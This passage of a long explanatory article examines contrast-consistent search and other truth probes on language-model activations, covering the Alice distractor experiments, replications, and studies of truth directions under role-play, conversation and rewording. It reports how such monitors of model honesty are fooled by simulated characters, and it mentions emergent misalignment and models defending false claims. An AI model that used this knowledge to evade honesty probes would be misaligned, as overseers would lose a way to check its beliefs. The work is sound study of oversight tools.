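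*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same four-way design (true or false, affirmative or negated) on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scores directions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A single axis, found without training, reached 0.938 on held-out pairs, and a linear probe on the full activations reached 0.989. Some information about truth therefore lies outside that axis, but the gap alone doesn't show that an XOR accounts for it.

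A probe's ability to read such features doesn't show that models use them, which is Marks's stricter question. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) examines this for a task in which the model decides whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The relevant feature is relative polarity, which is whether the sentences are both affirmative or both negated, and it has the form of an XOR. The researchers altered two parts of the activations, one that seemed to encode relative polarity and one that seemed to encode whether the sentences describe the same event. Altering both together produced the predicted change in the answer more reliably than altering either one alone. They caution that their controls don't exclude every alternative explanation. The model also needs relative polarity to do this task, so the result doesn't explain why LLaMA-2-13B would represent the XOR of "Alice"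 and "not".

CCS can find the feature even if the model doesn't use it, since the probe only has to be able to read it. Marks drew a further conclusion about the ordinary film reviews, with no inserted words. He had long wondered how the small models in the 2022 tests could follow such complicated prompts. If they represent XORs such as "the review contains *great*" XOR "the label is positive", a probe could score well on sentiment by matching words in the review to the label, without the model having worked out whether the text as a whole is true.

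## A stated opinion: "Alice thinks it is positive"

Few real datasets would end half of their questions in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues ran a second experiment with a more realistic distractor, a character's opinion of the film review.

### The prompt and the two scores

They kept the IMDb reviews, Chinchilla-70B, layer 30 and the fifty seeds, and replaced the inserted word with an expert called Alice.

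| Part of the prompt | Wording | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "Alice is an expert at classifying the sentiment of movie reviews." | Nothing |
| Endorsement | "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." | Nothing |
| Review | The text of the review | Differs between questions |
| Opinion | "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" | Random, half of the questions each |
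| Question | "What do you think?" | Nothing |
| Answer | "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative" | Differs between the halves of a pair |

Both halves of a contrast pair contain the same review and the same opinion from Alice, and differ only in the last word, which is the answer. The activation is now recorded at the answer because nothing comes after it.

The team again scored each probe twice, against the review's sentiment and against Alice's view. Since her view is random, she is right about half of the reviews. On those, a probe that follows her and a probe that follows the review give the same answer, so only the reviews she gets wrong tell them apart. Suppose a probe is correct on a share $a$ of the reviews Alice gets right, and sides with the review against her on a share $b$ of those she gets wrong. Then

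$$\text{ground-truth accuracy} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{Alice accuracy} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

and the first minus the second is $b - \tfrac{1}{2}$. A perfect sentiment probe has $a = b = 1$ and scores 100% and 50%. A probe that always follows Alice has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and scores 50% and 100%. One that guesses scores 50% on both. A ground-truth accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't show that a probe has found Alice's view, and the second score is needed to establish that.

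### Every method followed Alice

With Alice's opinion in the prompt, CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted her view accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS seeds did not split into two groups, although they had with "Banana" and "Shed".

In the team's plot of the first three principal components, the activations fall mainly into two groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group has smaller subgroups according to the review's sentiment. Sentiment accounts for less of the variation than Alice's opinion does. In a talk on the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, Vikrant Varma, one of its lead authors, pointed out that the activations separated much more cleanly by Alice's opinion than by the review's sentiment.

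The results may be more consistent between seeds because the feature CCS finds is more meaningful here. As in the word experiment, a probe with a low loss has to combine the distractor with the answer at the end of the text. Combining Alice's view with "positive" or "negative" shows whether the final answer agrees with her, whereas combining "Banana" with either word has no obvious meaning. Representing agreement would help a model predict text, so the feature probably stands out more, and CCS would then reach it from more starting points. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

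### Other datasets, models and layers

For BoolQ, the prompt presents Alice as an expert at answering questions who thinks the answer is true or false. For DBpedia, she is an expert at classifying topics and favours choice 1 or choice 2. The team ran these versions, and the IMDb one, on Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL. In every combination, the unsupervised methods most often found Alice's view, although CCS results varied more across seeds on T5-FLAN-XXL.

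With Chinchilla on DBpedia, PCA and k-means mostly withstood the inserted words but not Alice's opinion. This suggests that her opinion is a stronger distractor than an arbitrary word.

The team also repeated the experiment at different layers of Chinchilla, with a single mention of Alice's view. Every layer they tried had the same problem, so the choice of layer doesn't explain CCS's failure. Layer 30 was often good for recovering both the correct answer from ordinary prompts and Alice's view from the modified ones. A researcher who picks a layer because the probe does well on clean data may therefore pick one where the distractor is also easy to recover.

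### How often Alice has to repeat herself

Next, the team varied how many times Alice states her view, from zero to seven. They wrote a list of seven sentences and used the first one, the first two, and so on. For IMDb, the list starts with "Alice thinks it is positive", continues with "She says they fully express positive views" and "She is sure you also think it is positive", and ends with "She says definitely positive". The negative version replaces "positive" with "negative" throughout.

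In Chinchilla and T5-11B, stating Alice's view once was enough for the probes to track it. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect of one statement was too weak to see, but the same pattern appeared after several. The results for that model on the three datasets therefore come from prompts that state her view five times.

As with the inserted words, Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made T5-FLAN-XXL somewhat more robust. Repetition overcame this robustness, so the tuning seems to raise the strength a distractor needs without removing the problem.

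One sentence on the list, "She is sure you also think it is positive", puts social pressure on the reader as well as repeating Alice's opinion, and every sentence adds another "positive" to the prompt. The test therefore can't show whether T5-FLAN-XXL finally responded to Alice's insistence or to how often the word appeared.

### What the emphatic introduction adds

The prompt's introduction states that everyone copies Alice's answers. The prompt then gives her answer and asks for another person's view, so "I think it is positive" naturally follows "Alice thinks it is positive", whatever the review says. A defender of CCS could object that the experiment is unfair because every prompt gives the model good reason to expect agreement with Alice.

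The objection has some force if the experiment is meant to represent ordinary use, but less against its main conclusion. The review's sentiment doesn't depend on who copies whom, and CCS is meant to recover what is true when the text leads the model to say something else. Burns and colleagues wanted the method for models that imitate people's mistakes.

The published checks don't measure how much the introduction contributes. The team varied how many times Alice gives her view but always described her as an expert whom everyone copies. The condition with zero statements keeps this description and leaves out the opinion, so it could have shown whether the introduction alone disturbs the probes. But the team plotted only how well the probes predicted Alice's view, which should be near chance when the prompt doesn't state it. Comparing with the ordinary prompts wouldn't isolate the introduction's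 effect either, because those prompts also lack the question "What do you think?" and end in a different sentence.

### A weaker effect in six smaller models

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the IMDb experiment with the same Alice prompt on Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3. It trained fifty probes in each setting and scored them on a held-out 30% of the data.

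On Mistral-7B with the ordinary normalisation, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on the review's sentiment and the top-component method 68%, while logistic regression reached 85%. Most CCS probes were at chance on the sentiment, but only a few had learned Alice's view. The others had $a$ and $b$ both near one half in the formulas above, so Alice's opinion had disrupted the search even though these probes followed neither her nor the review. On the other five models, her opinion often distracted the probes, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

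Model size alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Chinchilla is about ten times as large as these models, but T5-11B isn't much larger than Mistral-7B, and one mention of Alice's view was enough in T5-11B. The two teams also used different layers, and the T5 activations came from the encoder, the part of that model that reads the input. Any of these could matter, and the replication doesn't separate their effects.

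The replication also recorded the answers the models gave when prompted directly, with and without Alice.

| Accuracy of the model's own answer (%) | Without Alice's opinion | With Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 51 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 59 |
| Phi-2 | 54 | 68 |
| Phi-3 | 93 | 92 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50 | 50 |

If a model had adopted Alice's view, its accuracy would have fallen to about 50%. Phi-3 had not, since it answered 92% of the questions correctly with her opinion in the prompt. For such a model, a probe that reports Alice's view would be less truthful than the model's own output, whereas CCS is meant to be more truthful. Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B provide little evidence on this point because they were at chance even without her opinion.

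### An opinion or a repeated word

Farquhar and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't know whether the feature they extracted tracks the beliefs of the simulated character, Alice. The results are equally compatible with the feature identifying whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt are the same word.

For example, take a glowing review that Alice calls negative. The contrast pair ends in "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative". A probe that detects whether the final answer is true according to Alice outputs 0 for the first text and 1 for the second. A probe that detects whether Alice's word and the final word match also outputs 0 and 1, without representing anything about who Alice is or what she believes. The outputs are the same for every combination:

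| Alice's word | Final word | True according to Alice? | Do the words match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 0 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 0 | 0 |
| negative | negative | 1 | 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every pair. For the glowing review, the averaged prediction is

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0 + (1 - 1)\right] = 0$$

so both answer "negative", in agreement with Alice and against the review. If she had called it positive, both would have answered "positive". No number of additional reviews, seeds or repetitions can separate the two hypotheses while the prompts have this form. The replication on six models can't separate them either, since it reuses the same words.

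The layer results are weak evidence for word matching. Detecting that a word appeared a few lines earlier probably takes less computation than working out what a character believes, so a word match should be readable from more layers. Alice's view was readable at every layer the team tried, but that would also happen if the model represented her opinion in an early layer and kept it in the later ones.

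A third possibility is that the probe picked up on how likely the earlier text made the final word. Since everyone copies Alice, the word that agrees with her is the likely one, so this account predicts the same four rows again. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that supervised truth probes may track how coherent or likely a text is instead of belief.

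### Why the difference matters

The probe misses the sentiment whichever account is correct, so the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to use CCS on film reviews. It does matter for the broader argument that Farquhar and colleagues draw from the experiment. They expect that better unsupervised methods, with stricter consistency requirements, could avoid trivial distractors such as "Banana". They speculate that such methods would still confuse a simulated character's beliefs with the model's own knowledge, because both are consistent in the same ways.

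Stricter requirements can easily exclude a word match. It satisfies the consistency loss, but there is no reason to expect it to stay consistent across conjunctions or paraphrases. Alice's beliefs, if the model represents them, might pass all of these tests. If the probe found a word match, the experiment is a more natural version of the "Banana" result and gives little support to the claim about simulated characters.

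The team had looked for clearer cases. The paper's online announcement describes a set of propositions they built to imply a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to see whether CCS would recover the beliefs of people with that stance. They mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. All but one of them still gave about 90 to 95% credence to the hypothesis that CCS can find the beliefs of other entities, and the remaining member gave it 75%.

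*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers indirect support for their view. It trained one probe to separate true from false statements and another to separate "era-believed" from "era-false" statements. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so a statement's position along one barely predicts its position along the other. A model can therefore represent what a group of people believed separately from what is true. But these probes were trained with labels, so the result doesn't show that an unsupervised method would find such beliefs, or that Chinchilla represented Alice's.

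### Experiments that would separate the accounts

An experiment can separate the accounts if it breaks the link between the word Alice uses and the opinion she holds.

| Sentence in the prompt | If the probe matches words, it predicts | If it tracks her opinion, it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Alice thinks it is positive | positive | positive |
| Alice thinks it is not positive | positive | negative |
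| Alice loved it | neither | positive |
| Alice's favourite word is "positive" | positive | neither |

The negated sentence gives the sharpest contrast between a probe that tracks Alice's opinion and one that matches words, but only if the prompts mix plain and negated opinions at random. If every prompt contained "not", the word-matching probe would give the reverse of Alice's opinion on every question, and after the usual sign correction the two probes would again look identical. With a random mix, her opinion and the word she uses agree on only half of the questions, so a probe that tracks one perfectly scores 50% on the other.

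Similar mixing would test whether the probe follows the likely final word. Half of the prompts could say that everyone copies Alice, and the other half that everyone contradicts her. The expected final word would then match her opinion in the first half and be the opposite in the second.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes a later experiment that removes the exact repetition, though that was not its purpose. The prompt contains two worked solutions to a maths problem, and a professor names a number as the answer. The text to be judged claims that the first solution is more correct than the second, and the contrast pair ends in "True" or "False". Since the professor never uses either word, a probe can't recover the professor's view by checking whether two such words match.

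The design doesn't exclude all surface matching, because the professor's number also appears in one of the two solutions. A model could detect this match without representing anyone's belief. It would still have to connect the matching solution to the claim and then to "True" or "False", which takes more steps than comparing two words. The test also uses a much milder introduction, in which the speaker is unsure and mentions the professor once.

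Separating a character's belief from the model's own also requires knowing what the model itself believes. To test existing probes on models that play a character, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the position its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question and discard the questions on which the assistant disagrees with the correct answer. They then have the model play a character with the opposite position and check whether eight earlier probes still recover the default belief.

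The same filter would improve the Alice experiment, although Alice is a person mentioned in the prompt rather than a role the model plays. Two of the six models in the replication performed at chance on the reviews even without her opinion, so when a probe on one of them fails to find the sentiment, it is unclear whether her opinion caused the failure.

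## An opinion the probe must infer: Alice and the word "company"

In the film-review experiment, the prompt stated Alice's opinion in the same words as the answers, so a probe could have found it by matching words. Farquhar and colleagues didn't expect real data to contain such an obvious textual marker. In their third experiment, the prompt described how Alice usually answers but never gave her answer to the question being asked.

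### Three worked examples and a dislike of capitalism

The questions come from DBpedia, where each text has one of fourteen topics, such as company, animal or film. The prompt lists the correct topic and a random wrong one as choices 1 and 2. Three worked examples with Alice's answers come before the test text.

| Worked example | Choices | Alice's answer, default prompt | Alice's answer, modified prompt |
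|---|---|---|---|
| A rock band's second album | Album, Building | Album | Album |
| An audio company | Company, Animal | Company | Animal |
| A drinks company | Album, Company | Company | Album |

In the modified prompt, each wrong answer is followed by an explanation that Alice is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "Company" even when it would be the usual answer, and that she won't use it in the next example either. Her answer to the test text is therefore easy to infer, although it isn't stated. The two halves of the contrast pair end in "Alice says 'Choice 1'" and "Alice says 'Choice 2'".

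The introduction is the same for every question, so a model can no longer find Alice's answer by matching words. For texts about companies, however, Alice always picks the option that isn't "Company", and a model can follow that rule without working out the topic.

A more serious problem is that the prompt ends with "Alice says 'Choice 1'", which is a claim about Alice, not about the topic. If she avoids "Company", then for a text about a company, the completed prompt that names the correct topic is false. A probe that detects whether the completed text is true should therefore agree with Alice. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an error because CCS is meant to recover the correct answer to the question, which is a fair standard for someone who wants to know the topic. But the prompt's wording makes the experiment weaker evidence that the probe found an opinion *instead of* the truth.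 If the prompt had ended with "The topic is choice 1", the completed text would have been true only when it named the correct topic.

### Why half of the texts are about companies

If all fourteen topics were equally common, a probe that followed Alice's opinion would still classify about 93% of the texts correctly. To make the effect visible, the team used a subset in which half of the texts are about companies and the rest cover the other thirteen topics.

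The split also makes the distractor stronger. A yes-or-no feature that is on for a share $q$ of the texts has variance $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.07 for one text in fourteen. A feature that separates company texts from the others therefore has nearly four times as much variance as it would in the full dataset, which makes PCA more likely to pick it up.

The even split creates a difficulty with the probe's sign. A probe that follows Alice perfectly is right about every other topic and wrong about every company, so it scores 50% overall, and so does its reverse. The usual procedure of keeping the better reading would choose between them arbitrarily. Farquhar and colleagues therefore fixed the sign on the non-company texts alone, where Alice and the correct answer agree. Accuracy on company texts can then fall all the way to zero, and different features leave different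 patterns:

| What the probe has learned | Accuracy on other topics | Accuracy on companies |
|---|---|---|
| The correct choice | 100% | 100% |
| Alice's choice | 100% | 0% |
| To recognise companies, but no other topic | about 54% | 100% |
| Only whether the text is about a company, whichever choice is correct | 50% | 50% |

The third row is slightly above chance on other topics because "Company" is the wrong option for one in thirteen of those texts, and the probe can rule it out. On the other texts, the probe performs at chance.

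### Results on three models

On Chinchilla with the default prompt, the unsupervised methods were accurate on both company texts and other topics. With the anti-capitalist prompt, almost half of the CCS seeds gave Alice's answer on company texts. Those seeds, like the rest, still did well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means remained accurate on company texts.

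In the talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Varma said the result appeared in about half of the probes trained with "something like CCS". The published results show this split only for CCS itself. The effect is also weaker than when the opinion is stated, in which case PCA and k-means also followed it.

T5-11B produced a different pattern. CCS scored about 60% on other topics and much higher on companies, close to the third row of the table. Farquhar and colleagues also conclude that the probe had mostly learned to recognise companies. PCA and k-means gave similar results, with less variation between seeds. The default prompt produced this pattern too, so Alice's politics can't be the cause. The even split is a more likely cause, since it makes "company" by far the most common topic.

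T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on both groups with both prompts. The team suspected that repeating Alice's attitude might have changed this, as repeating her stated opinion had, but did not test it.

### Whether PCA was still "sensitive"

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the accuracy scores understate the effect on PCA and k-means. In a plot of Chinchilla's first three principal components, the default prompt shows a possible separation by correct choice and another between company and non-company texts. With the anti-capitalist prompt, the second separation is clearer and the points form four distinct clusters. They take this as a sign that the methods are still "sensitive" to the change, and suggest that a detector might split the clusters by Alice's opinion instead of by topic.

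The plot supports only part of this claim. Its light and dark colours mark whether a text is about a company, not which choice Alice thinks is correct. A method that split the clusters by colour would fail, scoring 50% on both groups as in the last row of the table, but it would not have found Alice's opinion.

Alice's answer is the XOR of two features, the correct choice and whether the text is about a company. So if the four PCA clusters sit at the corners of a rectangle, no straight line can separate them by her answer. A linear probe can still find it in the full activations, which have many more dimensions, as some CCS seeds did. The clusters show only that the prompt made the company distinction stand out more, not that PCA was close to finding her answer.

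The team's claim about T5-FLAN-XXL is more modest and holds up better. The first component followed the correct choice and another grouping followed the company distinction. The team thinks this order was partly luck, since PCA doesn't guarantee that the correct choice comes first.

### The misleading prompt of 2022

These results seem to conflict with a test by Burns and colleagues, in which CCS stayed accurate on prompts meant to mislead the model. They began every prompt with seven questions that had absurd answers. One answer named Abraham Lincoln as president in 1955, and another placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates its context should answer the next question wrongly, even if it represents the correct answer internally.

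| Accuracy (%) | Calibrated zero-shot, normal | Calibrated zero-shot, misled | CCS, normal | CCS, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The prefix substantially reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers only for UnifiedQA, so the case for CCS depends mainly on that model. The 83.8% accuracy comes from probing UnifiedQA's encoder, but in the decoder, which produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the model's own answers did.

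It is also unclear whether the prefix misled the model or merely confused it. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, and they acknowledge that the drop may come from the unusual format. They also looked at UnifiedQA's most probable next words after a film review, and found that the prefix made irrelevant words more probable, including many numbers, which also appear in the prefix. They read this as some evidence of imitation, but distraction would explain it about equally well.

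Both results can hold because the two prompts affect the activations differently. The 2022 prefix is the same for every question, and normalisation subtracts any shift it causes equally in all the activations. The differences that remain depend on the question, and the prefix adds no obvious second yes-or-no property for CCS to find. Alice's introduction is also the same for every question, but it reverses her answer only when the topic is a company.

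A character who is wrong about every yes-or-no question gives the reverse of the correct answers. Since Burns and colleagues kept the better of a probe's two readings, a probe that tracked this character would have counted as a truth probe. The 2022 test therefore couldn't have detected the failure that Alice causes. There is little reason to think that failure occurred, because UnifiedQA still answered 70.9% of the questions correctly after the prefix, so it was hardly playing someone who is always wrong. The test shows that CCS on the encoder can withstand a confusing introduction, but a character who is wrong about some subjects is a harder test.

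### Beliefs implied by a political stance

The Google DeepMind team tried and failed to recover the beliefs behind a political stance. They removed the character from the prompt, so the model would have had to infer from the propositions whose view it was.

The team listed five possible reasons for the failure. Their hypothesis might be wrong. They thought it moderately likely that Chinchilla, a model from 2022, was not capable enough to notice the pattern, and moderately likely that the code had a bug. They thought it likely that the search had found no robust direction. The probes had also definitely failed to generalise from the training set to the set the team used to interpret them, and this may have caused the whole result.

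They became less confident that CCS can find other entities' beliefs, but still thought it likely. Keeping most of their confidence is reasonable, because the experiment could have gone wrong in so many ways. But that confidence rests on the prompts in which Alice's views are stated or described, and on a theoretical argument about how many agents a model can represent.

### Truth directions during a conversation

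More recently, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that separates true from false statements still does so when the model itself plays a character. Their paper, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, uses Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model. They asked it yes-or-no questions, appended each answer in turn, and trained a logistic regression on the activations at the answer to tell factual from non-factual answers. Unlike CCS, this probe uses labels.

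The researchers started with a short exchange in which a user declares "opposite day" and the model gives a few wrong answers. After it, non-factual answers to general science questions fell on the "factual" side of the direction. To find a direction that depended less on behaviour, the researchers added opposite-day examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. They then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had taken part, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

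For general questions, the improved direction stayed roughly reliable. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it reversed. They measured this with a margin, the sum over all questions of the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other one, and this margin became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Accuracy of Gemma's answers (%) | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
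|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not applicable |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not applicable | 0 |

The chakra results are more convincing than the consciousness results, because it is debatable which answers about a model's consciousness are factual. As with Alice and companies, a character with odd views on one subject changes the probe's readings on that subject and leaves its readings on others mostly intact. But here labelled training didn't prevent the reversal.

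Lampinen and colleagues interpret the change as role-play, not as a lasting shift in what the model knows. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings changed with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that becomes conscious. The Alice example falls between these cases because the prompt describes her from outside, like a character in a story, but the text ends with her answer. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may grow with model size.

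They also tried CCS. In an empty context, it usually found a direction that beat chance, but on questions about the topic of a long conversation, it usually did worse than chance. Unlike the labelled probe, it was also unreliable on general questions after a long conversation. They used only a handful of conversations and did not establish that the model relies on these directions when it answers.

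### Playing Darwin without believing him

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, whose labelled probes were described earlier, found much smaller changes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen characters from the past, ten of them historical figures and five generic types. For each character they wrote 120 statements that are false today but the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light. They then measured how far role-play moved the probe scores of these statements, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

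Prompting the model to play a character made it identify as that character every time, but had little effect on the truth readings. Fine-tuning (further training) on 300 answers written in character also had little effect on them. More intensive methods had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment is a broad shift towards harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice.

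| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Defended false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row isn't directly comparable because its statements are not a historical character's beliefs. The 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. On Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, the shifts were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

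Even light role-play had a selective effect. For all fifteen characters, prompting lowered the scores of false statements, but the drop was smaller for statements the character would have believed than for statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The believed statements still scored on the false side.

It is unclear why Gemma's readings reversed while Llama's barely moved. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own answer, while the Llama experiment read them at the end of a statement in the user's message. But the Llama researchers got similar results when they placed statements in the model's own turn. It may also matter that in the replayed conversations, the model had apparently already made the strange claims itself over several turns, whereas a prompt to play Darwin only sets up a character. The two experiments also used different models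 and subjects, and either could matter.

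## Three wordings of the same question

Farquhar and colleagues added a distractor to the prompt in the "Banana" and Alice experiments. In their next experiment, they added none and compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose for the same questions. The accuracy of the unsupervised methods still depended on the prompt.

### TruthfulQA with and without an instruction

The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions that language models tend to repeat. Each question has true and false answers, and the team inserted one at random. One half of the contrast pair then labels that answer "True", and the other labels it "False".

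| Part of the prompt | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Professor Smith was given the following instructions" | No | No | Yes |
| Instruction to answer literally | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Here are the Professor's responses" | No | No | Yes |
| Question, proposed answer, "True" or "False" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The instruction begins "Interpret each question literally, and as a question about the real world". It also asks for careful research, warns against common myths and requires the reply "I have no comment" unless the answer is completely certain. The team copied this text, professor included, from the creators of TruthfulQA, who had found that it improved the answers models wrote. They wanted a prompt that people would use without looking for a particular result. The literal version removes Professor Smith in case a named character makes a difference. (The paper's appendix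 words the prompts slightly differently from its main text and leaves out the closing phrase about the professor.)

On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave lower accuracy than either of the other prompts, most clearly for PCA and k-means, so the improvement doesn't depend on mentioning a professor. In plots of the first three principal components, true and false answers formed no visible groups with the plain prompt and somewhat clearer ones with the other two.

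The evidence from other models is weaker. Results for T5-11B were mostly at chance, so they reveal little about sensitivity to wording. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the main text reports that the differences were less systematic, although k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt. An appendix caption instead describes the pattern as the same in all models. The main text's description is safer to rely on, which leaves Chinchilla as the only clear case.

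### The argument from wording

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to interpret questions literally should not affect a method that detects a model's knowledge. The instruction does affect these methods, so they do not detect knowledge.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is a little too strong. A method could detect the model's knowledge with the literal prompt and something else with the plain one. The method would be unreliable, but its good results would not be accidental.

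The premise that wording shouldn't matter is also doubtful. Knowledge in Farquhar and colleagues' sense is stored in the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt, but activations depend on the prompt. If the model doesn't work out whether an answer is true while it processes the plain prompt, no probe can find the result in those activations. Burns and colleagues had said that their method works only if the model does work this out. The instruction also improved models' written answers, which suggests that it changes what a model computes and not only what a probe finds.

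The instruction may also change what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the question is what happens if you break a mirror, and the proposed answer is seven years of bad luck. That answer correctly reports the superstition but is false as a claim about the world. The plain prompt doesn't specify which reading is meant, while the literal prompt does. A good truth detector should therefore respond to the instruction on such questions.

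The truth may also have been readable without the instruction but stood out less. Suppose the differences between the halves of the contrast pairs have two independent parts. One is +4 or −4 depending on whether the proposed answer is true, and the other is +6 or −6 depending on whether it sounds like a popular belief. Their variances are 16 and 36, so PCA's top component follows the popular belief and scores 50% on truth. If the instruction doubles the first part to +8 or −8, its variance rises to 64, and PCA scores 100%. Logistic regression would score 100% in both cases. A moderate change in the activations can therefore abruptly change an unsupervised method's accuracy without any change in the model's knowledge.

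Comparing the supervised ceiling between prompts could help separate these explanations, since a lower ceiling with the plain prompt would mean that its activations contain less readable information about the truth. The team's ceiling can't distinguish them because it is accuracy on the training data.

### How much rewording changes the activations

Two later papers used labels to study the activations directly. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reworded statements with typos, negations, the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translations into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each reworded version, so a probe's failure to transfer from the original wording can't explain a drop in accuracy.

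True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like the models' training data, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly in their original form, with an AUC of at least 0.96, but the AUC fell steadily as perplexity rose. It also fell on TruthfulQA. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where it occurred even on questions the model answered correctly.

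This is good evidence that wording can change what a model represents, though heavy typos may also destroy some of a statement's meaning. It is less clear that this effect explains the TruthfulQA result, because the plain and literal prompts are both fluent English and contain the same question and answer.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied the effect of adding context, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. They told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute each statement. They subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one, then compared the direction and length of this difference with and without the context.

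The directions with and without context were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than context that agreed with it. Context also generally lengthened the difference vector, most consistently in the middle layers.

The change in length is more relevant to the TruthfulQA experiment than the rotation. Farquhar and colleagues trained new probes for each prompt, so a rotated direction alone would not have hurt accuracy. A longer difference raises the variance due to truth, which helps PCA find truth. But Adarsh and colleagues used contexts that give information about the statement, unlike "interpret each question literally". The difference they measured also includes whatever separates an instruction to support from an instruction to refute,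 because they did not subtract a separate average for each instruction as CCS does.

Whatever the explanation, someone using these methods has to choose a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues identified the better prompts by test accuracy, which requires labels. Their theorems imply that the CCS loss can't replace test accuracy for this purpose. This argument doesn't depend on whether a perfect detector would ignore wording.

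### The halved spread of 2022

Burns and colleagues reported that CCS cuts prompt sensitivity in half. For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across 8 to 13 wordings for each dataset, then averaged over the datasets.

| Spread across prompts (percentage points) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 5.7 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
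| Calibrated zero-shot | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression (ceiling) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

CCS varied about half as much as the models' own answers and not much more than the labelled probe. The mean again leaves out T0, where CCS varied more than calibrated zero-shot, with a spread of 3.3 compared with 2.7.

Even with a spread of 3.2 points, the best and worst of nine wordings will typically differ by nine or ten points if accuracies follow a bell curve. A small spread also doesn't show that a probe has found the truth, since a probe that scores 50% with every wording has no spread. Choosing a probe's sign with labels keeps its accuracy from falling below 50%, which also narrows the spread for probes near chance. This matters less for UnifiedQA, where CCS was far above chance and had well under half the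 spread of calibrated zero-shot.

The two papers also measured different things. Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all the wordings of a dataset and checked how its accuracy varied between them. Farquhar and colleagues trained a separate probe on each wording and checked whether the probes found the same thing. Results from a single probe should vary less between wordings because it has only one direction. The 2022 figures therefore don't rule out a large effect of wording on training, and the TruthfulQA result doesn't contradict those figures.

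### One template or several

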